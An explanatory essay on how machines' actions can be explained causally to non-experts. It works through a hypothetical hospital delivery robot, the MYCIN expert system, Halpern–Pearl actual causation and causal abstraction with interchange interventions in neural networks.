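# Explaining the causes of a machine's actions to non-experts

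## The question "why did it do that?" and who can answer it

An explanation of a machine's action says why the machine did it. People ask for one when a robot halts in a corridor, a bank's software turns down a loan, or a chatbot refuses a request. The research field that tries to provide these explanations is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. The person who receives the explanation often has no technical training. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from the social sciences and argued that most XAI work rested on the researchers' own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He wrote that the people who understand a decision-making model best are the wrong people to judge whether an explanation of it is useful to a lay user.

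### The parts of an explanation

A simple, hypothetical delivery robot in a hospital has two distance sensors, one on the left and one on the right. Each gives a whole-number reading from 0 (nothing near) to 3 (something very close). The robot stops when the readings add up to 4 or more, or when its battery is low. Otherwise it keeps driving. One afternoon it stops in a narrow stretch of corridor with a reading of 2 on each side and a full battery, and a nurse waiting for the parcel asks why.

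The action that needs explaining, which philosophers call the explanandum, is the robot's stop. The causes that an answer cites, the explanans, are chosen from what led up to it. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and any event worth explaining has a long and complicated one. The history of the stop includes the two walls, the readings, the number 4 in the program, the programmer who chose that number and the person who sent the parcel, which is more than anyone wants to hear.

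The choice depends on the contrast case, which is whatever the listener expected to happen instead. Miller calls this the "foil", a term he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. If the nurse expected the robot to drive on, the readings are a good answer, because with lower readings it would have driven on. But if the nurse expected it to slow down and squeeze through, the readings don't help, because they would have been just as high for a robot that slowed down. The nurse needs to know that this robot has no rule for slowing down. Miller gives the example of a woman called Elizabeth, who opens a door because she is hot. Her being hot explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either.

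A contrast case also makes explaining easier. Miller, again following Lipton, imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. The explainer need only cite the animal's six legs to show why a picture was labelled "beetle" rather than "spider", but would also have to cite the wings, the eyes and the missing sting to show why it was labelled "beetle" at all. Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question has a contrast case. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, think that some questions come from curiosity about how a thing came about, and that answering them requires an unbroken causal chain. The dispute matters little when a machine has done something puzzling, because a person who is puzzled already expected something else.

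The contrast case is a different outcome, which is easy to confuse with a different cause. Someone who asks what would have happened if the left reading had been 1 is changing a cause to see what follows. Researchers handle such questions with a structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each that defines how its value depends on the others.

### Four demands on an answer

A good answer to the nurse is causal, true, pitched at a level the nurse can use, and checkable.

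A causal answer has to cite something that helped make the robot stop. "It is safer to stop in tight spaces" is only a justification, because it gives a reason why stopping was a good thing to do but doesn't identify what caused the robot to stop.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the truth of an explanation "explanation accuracy" and distinguishes it from the accuracy of the decision. An account of why the robot stopped can be right even if the robot had ample room to pass and was wrong to stop. A separate principle, "meaningful", is met if the intended recipient understands the explanation. What people find meaningful depends on what they already know and changes as they gain experience with the system.

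An answer is checkable if somebody can test it against what the machine does. Phillips and colleagues noted in 2021 that there were standard measures of whether a system's decisions are correct, but that measures of whether its explanations are correct were still being developed. Checking matters because explainers can have aims other than informing people, and a listener who cannot check an explanation cannot tell whether it gives the true cause or just a convincing one. Miller notes that if the purpose is to win trust, or to get someone to act in a beneficial way, a less likely but more convincing explanation may work better than the true cause.

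These demands can conflict even for the robot. "Something was in its way" is easy to follow but false, because the corridor ahead was clear. "The left reading of 2 and the right reading of 2 reached the threshold of 4" is true, and an engineer can check it against the log, but it means nothing to a nurse unfamiliar with the readings. "The walls were too close on both sides" does better, because the nurse can understand it and check it by pushing the robot to a wider spot and watching whether it sets off. But this answer leaves out some detail. Nobody could work out from it that an object right up against one side, with nothing on the other, would not stop the robot, since readings of 3 and 0 add up to only 3. Phillips and colleagues describe this tradeoff generally, noting that a detailed explanation may be accurate but of little use to its audience, while a short one may be clear without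 fully characterising the system. In some cases, there is an exact answer to how much an abstraction (a description with fewer or coarser variables than the system's own workings) can leave out and still be true.

### Who can do the explaining

Anyone can read the delivery robot's rule, but most machines people ask about are harder to read, and a few terms help describe them. A planner is a program that works out a sequence of actions to reach a stated goal before the machine acts. A policy is a rule, often learned by trial and error, that gives an action for each situation. A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units with adjustable connections between them. Developers train it by adjusting those connections on examples until the outputs are good. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A language model is a neural network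 trained to predict the next piece of a text, which enables it to write. Its prompt is the text it receives as input, and a chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps it writes before its final answer.

Four kinds of explainer can try to answer a question about such a machine. The system itself can produce the account, called a self-explanation. A separate program, called an interpreter, can work only from the system's inputs and outputs. A second kind of interpreter can read the system's internal states, such as a network's activations. A human investigator can go through logs, run tests and talk to the people who built the system. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a survey, lays out the range of methods for the two kinds of interpreter, from external "black-box" techniques to analyses of a system's internals.

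Each explainer has access to different evidence. The robot could print its rule and the two readings, if someone had written the code for it. An interpreter outside the robot would have to infer the rule from many trips. If the battery never ran low on those trips, the interpreter would conclude that the robot's actions depend only on the readings, and it would wrongly explain the first stop caused by a low battery. An interpreter with access to the robot's memory could look up both the sum of the readings and the state of the battery. The human investigator could do all of this, and could also ask the programmer why the threshold is 4 and not 5, which no record of the robot's trip would show.

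### MYCIN

Researchers took up the gap between a record of what a program did and its makers' reasons in the 1970s, with MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules, most of them with a number for how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism causing an infection, by looking up the rules relevant to that goal and turning their conditions into new goals. When it needed a fact about the patient, it printed a question for the doctor.

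MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter from the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule behind the program's current question. The group realised that an English version would partly justify the question to a physician, and by 1973 the program could print one. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY, extended it so that the user could follow the reasoning upward, and added a second command, HOW. When the researchers later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

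*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the WHY and HOW commands worked. During a consultation, MYCIN stored a tree of its goals, with the rules it had tried for each one and whether they had succeeded. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down. In one sample session, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism. It then lists three facts already established from the laboratory results, followed by the rule it is applying: if the infection was not acquired in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, the program shows the next goal up, which is to identify the organism. Using HOW on one of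 the three facts brings up the rule that established it, while using it on another brings up the doctor's own reply to question 11.

These answers did well on three of the four demands. The rule on the screen really had triggered the question, the program took it from a record of the run, and each rule had a number that anyone could use to look it up. But Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, judged that the answers accurately described only part of the reasoning, since a user who wanted the overall scheme had to call up every rule involved.

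William Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* identified the larger weakness by examining a flawed attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule reads: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug binds into growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, and people do not want blackened teeth. None of this was in the program, so MYCIN could only give the rule as its reason for withholding the drug. Clancey called the missing material "support knowledge". The doctors who supplied the rules had not deliberately left it out. When asked, physicians very often could not justify rules they followed every day, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. The reasoning behind a rule stays the same from one patient to the next, so neither the doctor nor the program has to go through it to reach the right prescription.

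The rule trace was a true and complete account of the computation, but the question "Why no tetracycline?" has more than one meaning. It can mean "which step in the program led to this?", and MYCIN answered that. A student is more likely to mean "why is there such a rule?" Doctors adopted the rule because tetracycline can damage teeth, so the damage is as much a part of the causal history of the advice as the rule is. But that history predates the run, and the stored tree covered only the run itself. Davis had himself pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to respond to other readings of WHY.

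MYCIN's answers could be true and still mislead, as the order of its questions shows. If the program asked whether a patient was an alcoholic before it asked about steroids, a doctor would suspect a diagnostic strategy. In fact, Clancey explains, the program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which reflected only the order in which people had entered them. But the people who wrote the rules had often arranged the conditions inside a rule deliberately, for example to establish that the patient had meningitis before considering whether it was bacterial. MYCIN could not tell the deliberate ordering from the accidental one. According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, its designers had wanted a simple and uniform format for all the rules. This format made any rule easy to translate into English, but it also hid the different purposes that rules and conditions served.

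Supplying the missing reasons raised new difficulties. A causal explanation can continue into ever finer steps, and Clancey observed that the one for tetracycline soon reaches the theory of chemical bonding. Teachers sometimes stop at an explanation that is convenient but false. Medical students had long learned that a low glucose level in the fluid around the brain and spine points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but it remains a good way to remember the sign.

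Researchers tried two fixes in the early 1980s. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that stored causal chains and let users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10, so that a novice who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones got two steps and could request more. They also describe a system by Swartout that gave advice on doses of the heart drug digitalis. A second program wrote the advising program from medical principles supplied by an expert and recorded each decision it made, and the system could draw on this record when a user asked for an explanation. Swartout's method requires a recorded decision for each piece of the program. The connections in a neural network get their values from training, and no author has recorded a reason for any one of them.

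## What makes something a cause of the action

Even when nobody has recorded a reason, an explainer can look for causes by working out what the machine would have done if something had been different. A structural causal model makes such questions precise. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) divides the model's variables into exogenous variables, which describe the background and get their values from factors outside the model, and endogenous variables, which get their values from the model's equations.

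### The robot as a set of equations

The delivery robot needs four endogenous variables. L and R are the left and right readings, B is 1 if the battery is low and 0 if it isn't, and S is 1 if the robot stops and 0 if it drives on. The corridor and the state of charge are background, and they set L, R and B. The robot's rule is the equation for S:

S = 1 if L + R ≥ 4 or B = 1; otherwise S = 0.

The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, so the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, not the reverse. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. If a technician unplugs the left sensor and feeds in a 0, she is intervening on L, and S may change. If she overrides the brakes instead, she is intervening on S, and the sensor readings at that moment stay the same.

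A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened under an intervention. "If the left reading had been 1, the robot would have driven on" is true in the model if the equations give S = 0 when L is set to 1 and the background stays the same. It is true for the afternoon when both readings were 2 and the battery was full, because the readings would then have added up to only 3.

Interventions separate causes from things that merely accompany them. Suppose the robot has a warning lamp that lights when the battery is low. The lamp is on at every low-battery stop, but forcing it off would not get the robot moving.

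The method may look circular, since the equations already contain causal claims. Halpern and Pearl answer that the equations express general knowledge, such as the fact that a low battery stops this robot. That knowledge alone doesn't settle which events caused one particular stop, which is what the method is meant to determine.

### Two causes that are each enough

Under the simplest test, an event is an actual cause of the robot's stopping if the robot would not have stopped without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It works well for the two readings of 2, because the robot would have kept moving if either had been lower.

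On a later trip, the left reading is 2, the right reading is 3 and the battery is low. If either reading had been 0, the robot would still have stopped because of the low battery. If the battery had been full, the robot would still have stopped because the readings add up to 5. None of the three passes the test, so the stop appears to have no cause, even though the low battery and the combined readings were each enough to stop the robot.

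Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but allow an explainer to run it under a contingency, with some of the other variables set to chosen values. If the battery had been full, for example, the stop would have depended on the left reading. Their definition has three clauses. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if:

- **AC1:** the event and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** someone can divide the endogenous variables into a group Z, which contains the candidate cause, and a group W, and can choose values for W and a different value for the candidate, so that (a) with both changes made, the outcome disappears; and (b) with the candidate at its actual value, the outcome remains, even if only some of W take their chosen values and any of Z go back to their actual values.
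- **AC3:** no smaller part of the event satisfies the first two clauses.

AC2(a) requires the event to be necessary for the outcome under the contingency. AC2(b) requires it to be sufficient, which prevents the explainer from calling any event a cause by choosing a strange enough contingency. AC3 removes irrelevant extras, such as the sneeze in "the battery was low and somebody sneezed".

To test whether the low battery is a cause, we put the left reading into W and set it to 0. With a full battery, the robot then drives on, since 0 + 3 is 3. With a low battery, it stops whether the left reading is 0 or back at 2, so the low battery is a cause. The left reading is also a cause, with the battery as the contingency, and so is the right reading.

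This wording of AC2(b) corrects the original 2001 version, which required all of W to take their chosen values together. Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample in which A loads B's gun, B never fires, and C shoots the prisoner with his own gun. The original version wrongly made A's loading of the gun a cause of the death. Under both versions, each of the robot's readings is a cause, and so is the low battery.

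Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, restricted the contingencies further by letting an explainer freeze other variables only at the values they actually had. AC2(b) then follows automatically, so Halpern drops it. Each reading still fails the test when the battery is frozen at "low", and the battery still fails when the readings are frozen, so none of the three is a cause by itself. The low battery paired with either reading does pass, because changing both would have let the robot go. Halpern calls each member of such a pair "part of a cause". *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, a 2024 paper, also uses this version because it builds on the limitations of the earlier ones.

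The older verdict is closer to ordinary speech, since people readily call the low battery a cause. The newer one has the advantage of separating cases where either factor was enough from cases where both were needed. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition is right, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

All the versions give the same answer to a related puzzle. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw is the cause, but a model containing only the two throws and the bottle can't show this, because the throws play identical roles in it. The model also needs variables for whose rock hit. Billy's rock didn't hit, and if that fact is held fixed, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw.

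Suppose the robot's program checks the battery first and, if the charge is low, stops the robot without running the distance rule. We can add a variable for each rule that records whether it fired. If "distance rule fired" stays fixed at no, a full battery would have let the robot drive on, so the low battery is a cause by itself and the readings are not part of a cause. Halpern and Pearl conclude more generally that anyone arguing that one thing rather than another was the cause must find a variable whose value depends on which it was. In a shooting, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered.

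### What the listener already knows

A cause that the listener already knows about explains nothing to them. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, therefore define explanation relative to the situations that the listener considers possible. The outcome must occur in all of these situations, and the proposed explanation must satisfy conditions AC1 and AC2 in each one where it holds. The explanation must also contain nothing superfluous, and the listener must consider it possible but not already know it.

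If an engineer knows the robot's rule but has been told only that the robot stopped, "The battery was low" explains the stop to her, because a low battery is a cause of the stop in every situation where the battery is low. "The left reading was 2" doesn't explain it, because for all she knows the right reading was 0 and the battery alone was responsible. "Both readings were 2" does explain it. Nothing can explain the stop to someone who already knows the rule, the readings and the battery level.

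This definition allows false explanations. "The battery was low" would qualify for the engineer even when the battery was full, because she can't rule it out. Halpern and Pearl point out that the definition can easily be changed to require that explanations be true, and this is needed when explaining a real machine's action.

A listener may also not know the rule. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors about Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who already knows about his job needs to hear how asbestos leads to cancer, while someone who already knows that needs to hear about his job. Their general definition covers both cases because it allows an explanation to include both facts and information about the causal model. The nurse in the corridor can see the walls, so she needs the rule, "it stops when both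 sides are close", while the engineer on the phone needs the readings.

Most everyday answers are only partial explanations by this standard. "Victoria went to the Canary Islands" explains her tan unless the islands were cloudy and she got it at a salon. If the listener puts the chance of sun at 0.9, given the tan and the trip, the explanation has a "goodness" of 0.9. An answer can have high goodness and still be useless, as "there was oxygen in the air" is for a forest fire. Halpern and Pearl therefore also measure explanatory power, which depends on how likely the explanation would have been to cause the outcome, judged before the outcome was known. More detailed answers tend to have more power but are less likely to be true, and they offer no rule for balancing the two.

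### How people choose among the causes

Many causes usually satisfy the formal definition. Miller reports that people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event, and that they select one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, with biases influencing which ones they choose.

The contrast case helps determine what counts as a cause. Halpern and Pearl build it into their definition by changing condition AC2(a) so that the intervention must produce the particular alternative the listener had in mind, rather than just remove the outcome. In their example, a forest burned in June after heavy April rain. Without the rain, lightning would have burned it in May, so the rain didn't cause the fire, but it did cause the fire to happen in June rather than May. By this test, the readings didn't cause the robot to stop rather than slow down, since no reading makes it slow down.

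Miller's survey also covers how abnormality influences which event people call the cause. Suppose the robot's battery runs low every afternoon, and today someone has parked a linen trolley in the corridor. A porter who knows about the battery will probably blame the trolley, while a technician who is used to cluttered corridors but expects a charged battery will blame the battery. Both events are part of the causal history, and the two people differ only in what they take for granted.

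Miller's survey also covers controllability. The width of the corridor contributed to the stop as much as the trolley did, but nobody on the ward can widen the corridor, so "someone left a trolley there" is the more natural answer. It is also more useful for preventing another stop. However, looking for a controllable cause may lead people to look for someone to blame.

Telling people how often something happens is a poor substitute for telling them its cause. Miller notes that people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as an explanation unless they are also told what causes the generalisation to hold. The nurse would still ask why if told, "It stops there nine times out of ten."

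### Three answers to "why"

Selecting among the candidate causes is harder when the machine has learned its rule, because some of them are then much further from the action than others. For example, the robot might have learned its threshold in training, where its developers penalised it for scraping walls and it learned to stop whenever the readings added up to 4 or more. The model of this robot needs a variable H for the threshold, with "L + R ≥ H" in the equation for S, and a variable for the size of the penalty, on which H depends.

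If this robot stops with readings of 2 and 2 and a full battery, there are at least three true answers to "why?" "The walls were close on both sides" describes a feature of the input. "It treats a combined reading of 4 as too tight" describes an internal mechanism. "Its developers penalised it heavily for scraping walls" is about the training that produced the mechanism. Each can pass the but-for test, because the robot would have gone through if a reading had been lower, if the threshold had been 5, or if a smaller penalty had led to a threshold of 5.

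The answer a listener wants depends on the contrast case. Someone who asks why the robot stopped here and not ten metres back needs to know about the input, because the threshold and the training were the same in both places. If they ask why this robot stopped where another model drove through, they need to know about the mechanism. If they ask why anybody would build a robot like that, they need to know about the training, just as the student asking about tetracycline needed the medical reason behind MYCIN's rule. "We trained it to be careful" may be true, but it is a poor answer to the first question because the robot had the same training when it was driving without stopping.

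The answers also differ in how hard they are to check. Anyone can push the robot to a wider spot. Changing the threshold requires access to the program, and testing the claim about the penalty requires retraining the robot.

### The modeller's choices

All these verdicts depend on a model, and someone has to choose its variables. Halpern shows how this choice can change the answer. Lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to burn down a forest, so under the modified definition each is only part of a cause. Adding variables for whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both makes the lightning and the match each a full cause, although the forest burns in exactly the same circumstances as before. Adding only the variable for "match alone" makes the lightning the sole cause, and the match is no longer part of any cause.

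The same technique works on the robot. An engineer can make the low battery the only cause by adding a single variable for "walls close and battery fine", even if the program checks both conditions every time.

Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on the values that a variable could have taken. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause. Under the earlier versions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped 0 or 100.

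An explainer also has to choose what counts as normal. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned. Under the earlier versions, the antidote caused the drinker to survive, because it would have saved them if there had been poison. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that causality must involve more than structural equations, and added a theory of what normally happens. An explainer can then disregard contingencies that are less normal than the actual situation, such as the poisoning. But this makes the causes of an event depend on somebody's view of what is normal.

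Halpern and Pearl call the dependence on a model "a feature of our model, not a bug". They think it rightly focuses the argument on which model better represents the things people want to reason about, and they add that people have this kind of argument all the time in court and in ordinary conversation. Halpern defends the extra forest-fire variables in a similar way, arguing that a modeller who includes the mechanism presumably cares how the fire came about.

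The reply is more convincing for a machine than for a forest, because people can often check whether a variable corresponds to anything inside the machine. The engineer's extra variable, for whether the distance rule fired, describes a real step if the robot's program skips that rule when the battery is low, but it describes nothing the program computes if the program always runs both checks. This is harder to check in a neural network, because it computes a great many unlabelled numbers and the modeller has to decide which to group into coarser variables. Normality is less of a problem if it only guides the choice among causes already identified using the model. The porter and the technician can then disagree about what to mention while agreeing on what caused the stop.

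### Finding causes in a log

A program's own steps can serve as the variables in a causal analysis, so nobody has to invent them. In *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015) look for causes in a log of the steps that several programs carried out, to establish who is accountable when a security protocol fails. They build on the same counterfactual tradition as Halpern and Pearl but use their own definition of cause, which applies to sequences of program steps.

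The method works in two phases. The first finds a minimal opening portion of the log that is enough to guarantee the failure. The second removes "progress enablers", steps that had to happen for a program to continue but whose results made no difference. To test a step, the investigator replaces it with a dummy that returns an arbitrary value. If the failure occurs whatever the value, the step's result was irrelevant.

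In the paper's main example, a user wants to log in to a server and asks three notaries whether a cryptographic key belongs to it. The user's program waits for all three replies and accepts the key if at least two confirm it. An attacker substitutes a different key, all three notaries falsely confirm it, and the attacker gets the password and enters the account. Any two false replies would have been enough, so the analysis gives three independent causes. Each includes a different pair of false replies and treats the third reply only as a progress enabler, meaning that the program had to receive it to continue but its content didn't matter.

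The user's program is also part of the cause, although it did exactly what the protocol required. Datta and colleagues distinguish causing a failure from breaking the rules, and they use the film *Flight* to show that someone can break the rules without causing the failure. A pilot drinks and takes cocaine before a flight, and the plane goes into a dive, but the cause is a part that the maintenance staff should have replaced. Their formal language has no branching or loops, so some of the supporting definitions would have to change before the method could be applied to ordinary software.

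For the trip with readings of 2 and 3 and a low battery, the same kind of test on the robot's log would find two independent causes if the program runs both checks. The two readings together were enough to stop the robot whatever the battery check returned, and the low battery was enough whatever the readings were. Halpern's modified definition instead pairs the low battery with one reading at a time, and someone would have to change both parts of one of these pairs to get the robot moving. A nurse who hears only that the battery was low would charge the robot and find that it still wouldn't move.

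## When a simpler description is still true of the system

Any explanation short enough for a non-expert leaves something out, and it isn't obvious how much it can omit and still be true. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023) describes the same problem for neural networks. A complete causal explanation of a network is easy to get, because its developers can read every connection and activation, but it doesn't give anyone a sense of understanding. Explanations in everyday concepts are also easy to get, but they are hard to trust because any of them might be a "just-so" story. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simpler causal model is true of a more detailed one.

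### Two models and a map

Suppose the robot's battery is charged. The detailed model then needs only the outcome S and the two readings, L and R, which can form 16 different pairs. The coarse model has two variables, O for "obstacle" and S for "stops", and one equation, S = O, which means that the robot stops when it detects an obstacle and otherwise drives on.

Nothing in the robot's program is called "obstacle", so someone has to supply a map that translates states of the detailed model into states of the coarse one. Here the map sets O to 1 if the readings add up to 4 or more, and to 0 otherwise. It leaves S unchanged.

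To test the coarse model, a technician disconnects both sensors and feeds in readings of 3 and 1. If she intervenes first and simplifies afterwards, the detailed equation gives S = 1, because 3 + 1 is 4, and the map turns the resulting state into "obstacle, stopped". If she simplifies first, the map turns her intervention into "set O to 1", and the coarse equation gives S = 1, which is again "obstacle, stopped".

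The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if the two routes end in the same state for every intervention that the map can translate. If τ (tau) is the map between states and ω (omega) is the map between interventions, then for each intervention i:

τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the coarse model.

The obstacle description passes this test. Six pairs of sensor readings add up to 4 or more (1 and 3, 2 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 1, 3 and 2, and 3 and 3), and for each of them both routes end in "obstacle, stopped". For the other ten pairs, both routes end in "no obstacle, driving". The description is therefore true for all 16 pairs, even though it has only two values.

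Some interventions on the detailed system have no equivalent in the coarse model. If the technician sets the left reading to 3 and leaves the right sensor connected, O could be 0 or 1, depending on the right sensor. The definition in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, covers only interventions that set all the detailed variables behind a coarse variable together. The coarse model can therefore still be true of the system, even though it can't be used to predict the effect of setting the left reading alone.

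*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) introduced the requirement that the two routes agree, and called a coarse model that meets it an "exact transformation" of the detailed one. The paper was written with cases like heating a gas in mind. A litre of gas contains about 10²² molecules, and an exact transformation would let a physicist reason directly about temperature and pressure and get the same answer as by tracking every molecule.

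Their definition of an exact transformation was too weak, because it required only that some suitable map between interventions exist. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a coarse model that meets the definition despite having lost a real causal link. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern fixed this by letting the map between states determine the map between interventions. They also defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each coarse variable has its own group of detailed variables and no groups overlap. Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied this relation to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

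Geiger, Potts and Icard later proved that a coarse model is a constructive abstraction exactly when someone can build it from the detailed model with three operations. The first merges variables, as when we combine the two readings into one variable with 16 values. The second merges values, as when we reduce the 16 to "obstacle" and "no obstacle". The third drops a variable and connects its causes directly to its effects, as when we leave out the brake motor between the robot's rule and its wheels.

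### Descriptions that are partly right

A porter who has only ever watched the robot's left side might say, "It stops when the left reading is 2 or more." The coarse variable is now whether L is at least 2, and the map ignores R. This description agrees with the robot on 12 of the 16 pairs and fails on four:

| Left | Right | Sum | The description predicts | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | drives on | stops |
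| 2 | 0 | 2 | stops | drives on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | stops | drives on |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | stops | drives on |

Faithfulness can then be measured as the share of interventions for which the two routes agree. The obstacle description scores 100% (16 out of 16), and the porter's description scores 75%. Geiger, Potts and Icard similarly define faithfulness as the degree to which a simple model approximates an abstraction of the detailed one, building on *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019).

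A score of 75% is only 12.5 percentage points higher than a description could get without mentioning any cause. The robot drives on for ten of the 16 pairs, so "it never stops" would score 62.5%.

The score also depends on which cases are included. In all four failures, the left and right readings differ. When the readings are equal, they add up to 4 or more exactly when the left one is at least 2, so the porter's description is always right. In a hospital where the robot always drives down the middle of the corridor, nobody would notice the mistake until someone parked a trolley on one side. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) addresses this problem in neural networks by sorting a network's inputs into groups within which a coarse model holds almost perfectly, then training a classifier to recognise which new inputs belong in those groups. In the robot's case, "this is right when both sides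 are equally close" would be a more useful caveat than "this is right 75% of the time".

A model that fits a system imperfectly can sometimes be the better explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that correctly judges whether two things are the same, except for one pair that it labels the same when they differ. A coarse model with an exception for that pair would fit the network perfectly, but it would include the mistake as part of the rule. The simpler model, without the exception, may explain more because an explainer can then say that the network got this pair wrong.

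### Leaving something out and getting something wrong

"It stops when it detects an obstacle" is still true even though it leaves out which side the walls were on, how close they were, and that there are two sensors. A description omits detail when the map gives different detailed states the same coarse value, as it does for sensor readings of (2, 2) and (1, 3). A description is false when the two routes disagree, as they do for the porter's description at readings of (3, 0).

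A description can safely ignore the differences between states that have the same effect on whatever it is supposed to predict. Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical case where the ignored differences mattered. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol combines two kinds, LDL and HDL. By the consensus the paper cites, LDL is harmful and HDL is protective, so two diets could raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart.

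An explanation can add up the robot's readings without making the same mistake, because whether the robot stops depends only on the total. If the robot instead steered away from the nearer wall, the total couldn't explain which way it turned, since readings of 3 and 1 would send it one way and readings of 1 and 3 the other, with the same total. Whether a coarse variable is safe to use therefore depends on the effect being explained.

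Another kind of omission misleads when listeners fill the gap with something false, and it does the most harm when they act on it. The obstacle description is strictly true, since the robot does stop whenever there is an obstacle, but most people would take it to mean that the robot stops only then. Read that way, as the equation S = O, it is right in 22 of the 32 cases across both battery states. When the battery is low, the robot stops for all 16 pairs, and the equation is right about only six of them. A nurse who heard the description during a low-battery stop would push the robot to an open space and wait for it to set off. Adding "or when its battery is low" would prevent this mistake.

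The listener may also not know how the description's terms map onto the robot's readings. The obstacle description scored 100% with "obstacle" defined as readings that add up to 4 or more, but nobody gives the nurse that definition. She would call a cupboard right up against one side of the robot an obstacle, though it wouldn't stop the robot, and she would see nothing in the way in the narrow corridor that did stop it. The coarse model is true under the engineer's map but false under the nurse's, so the explainer has to choose words whose ordinary meaning comes close to the definition, or give the definition. More than one description can pass this test, and which one to offer depends on the listener.

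### Copying a state from one run into another

Checking the 16 pairs of readings tests only the robot's inputs and outputs. Suppose an engineer says, "It adds up the two readings and stops if the total is too high." A second robot could behave identically by looking up each pair in a stored table of 16 answers. The engineer's description would be false of that robot, because it never adds the readings.

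To tell the two robots apart, the technician has to look inside them. If the first robot keeps the total in its memory, she can run it with readings of 3 and 2 and note the total, 5. She then runs it again with readings of 1 and 0 and overwrites the new total, 1, with 5. If the robot stops even though almost nothing is near it, the stored total controls the stopping. She can't do this with the table robot because it has no total to overwrite.

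An interchange intervention sets one of the system's internal variables to the value it would have had for a different input, then lets the rest of the computation continue. If the simpler description is true of the system, the output should change exactly as the description predicts.

A common test case for neural networks is a puzzle about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. One natural method is to check each pair and then see whether the two results agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small hand-built network that works this way. Two of its units subtract the first pair's inputs from each other, one in each direction, and replace any negative result with zero. Both units are zero exactly when the inputs match, so together they correspond to "the first pair matches". Two more units do the same for the second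 pair. The coarse model, which describes only the method above, leaves out the network's next four units.

Suppose this network receives a matching first pair and a non-matching second pair, and so answers "no". A researcher then replaces the values of the second pair's two units with their values from a run in which that pair matched. The coarse model predicts that the answer will change to "yes", and it does, although the input still contains a pair that doesn't match.

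When a network learns the puzzle from examples, its neurons tend to carry parts of several pieces of information at once. Geiger and several colleagues trained such a network and couldn't find any groups of neurons that matched the steps of the method. They found the steps after rotating the space of activations, which replaces individual neurons with directions that are each a weighted mixture of many neurons. They could then swap the value along a direction instead of the value of a neuron.

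They found the rotation with a procedure called distributed alignment search. A computer swaps the values along some directions between many pairs of runs, compares the network's outputs with the coarse model's predictions, and adjusts the rotation to reduce mismatches, without changing the network's own connections. The researchers then test the finished rotation on pairs of runs they had set aside. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes this accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness, like the porter's 12 out of 16. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that it checks only the coarse model's final output and ignores the variables and links in between.

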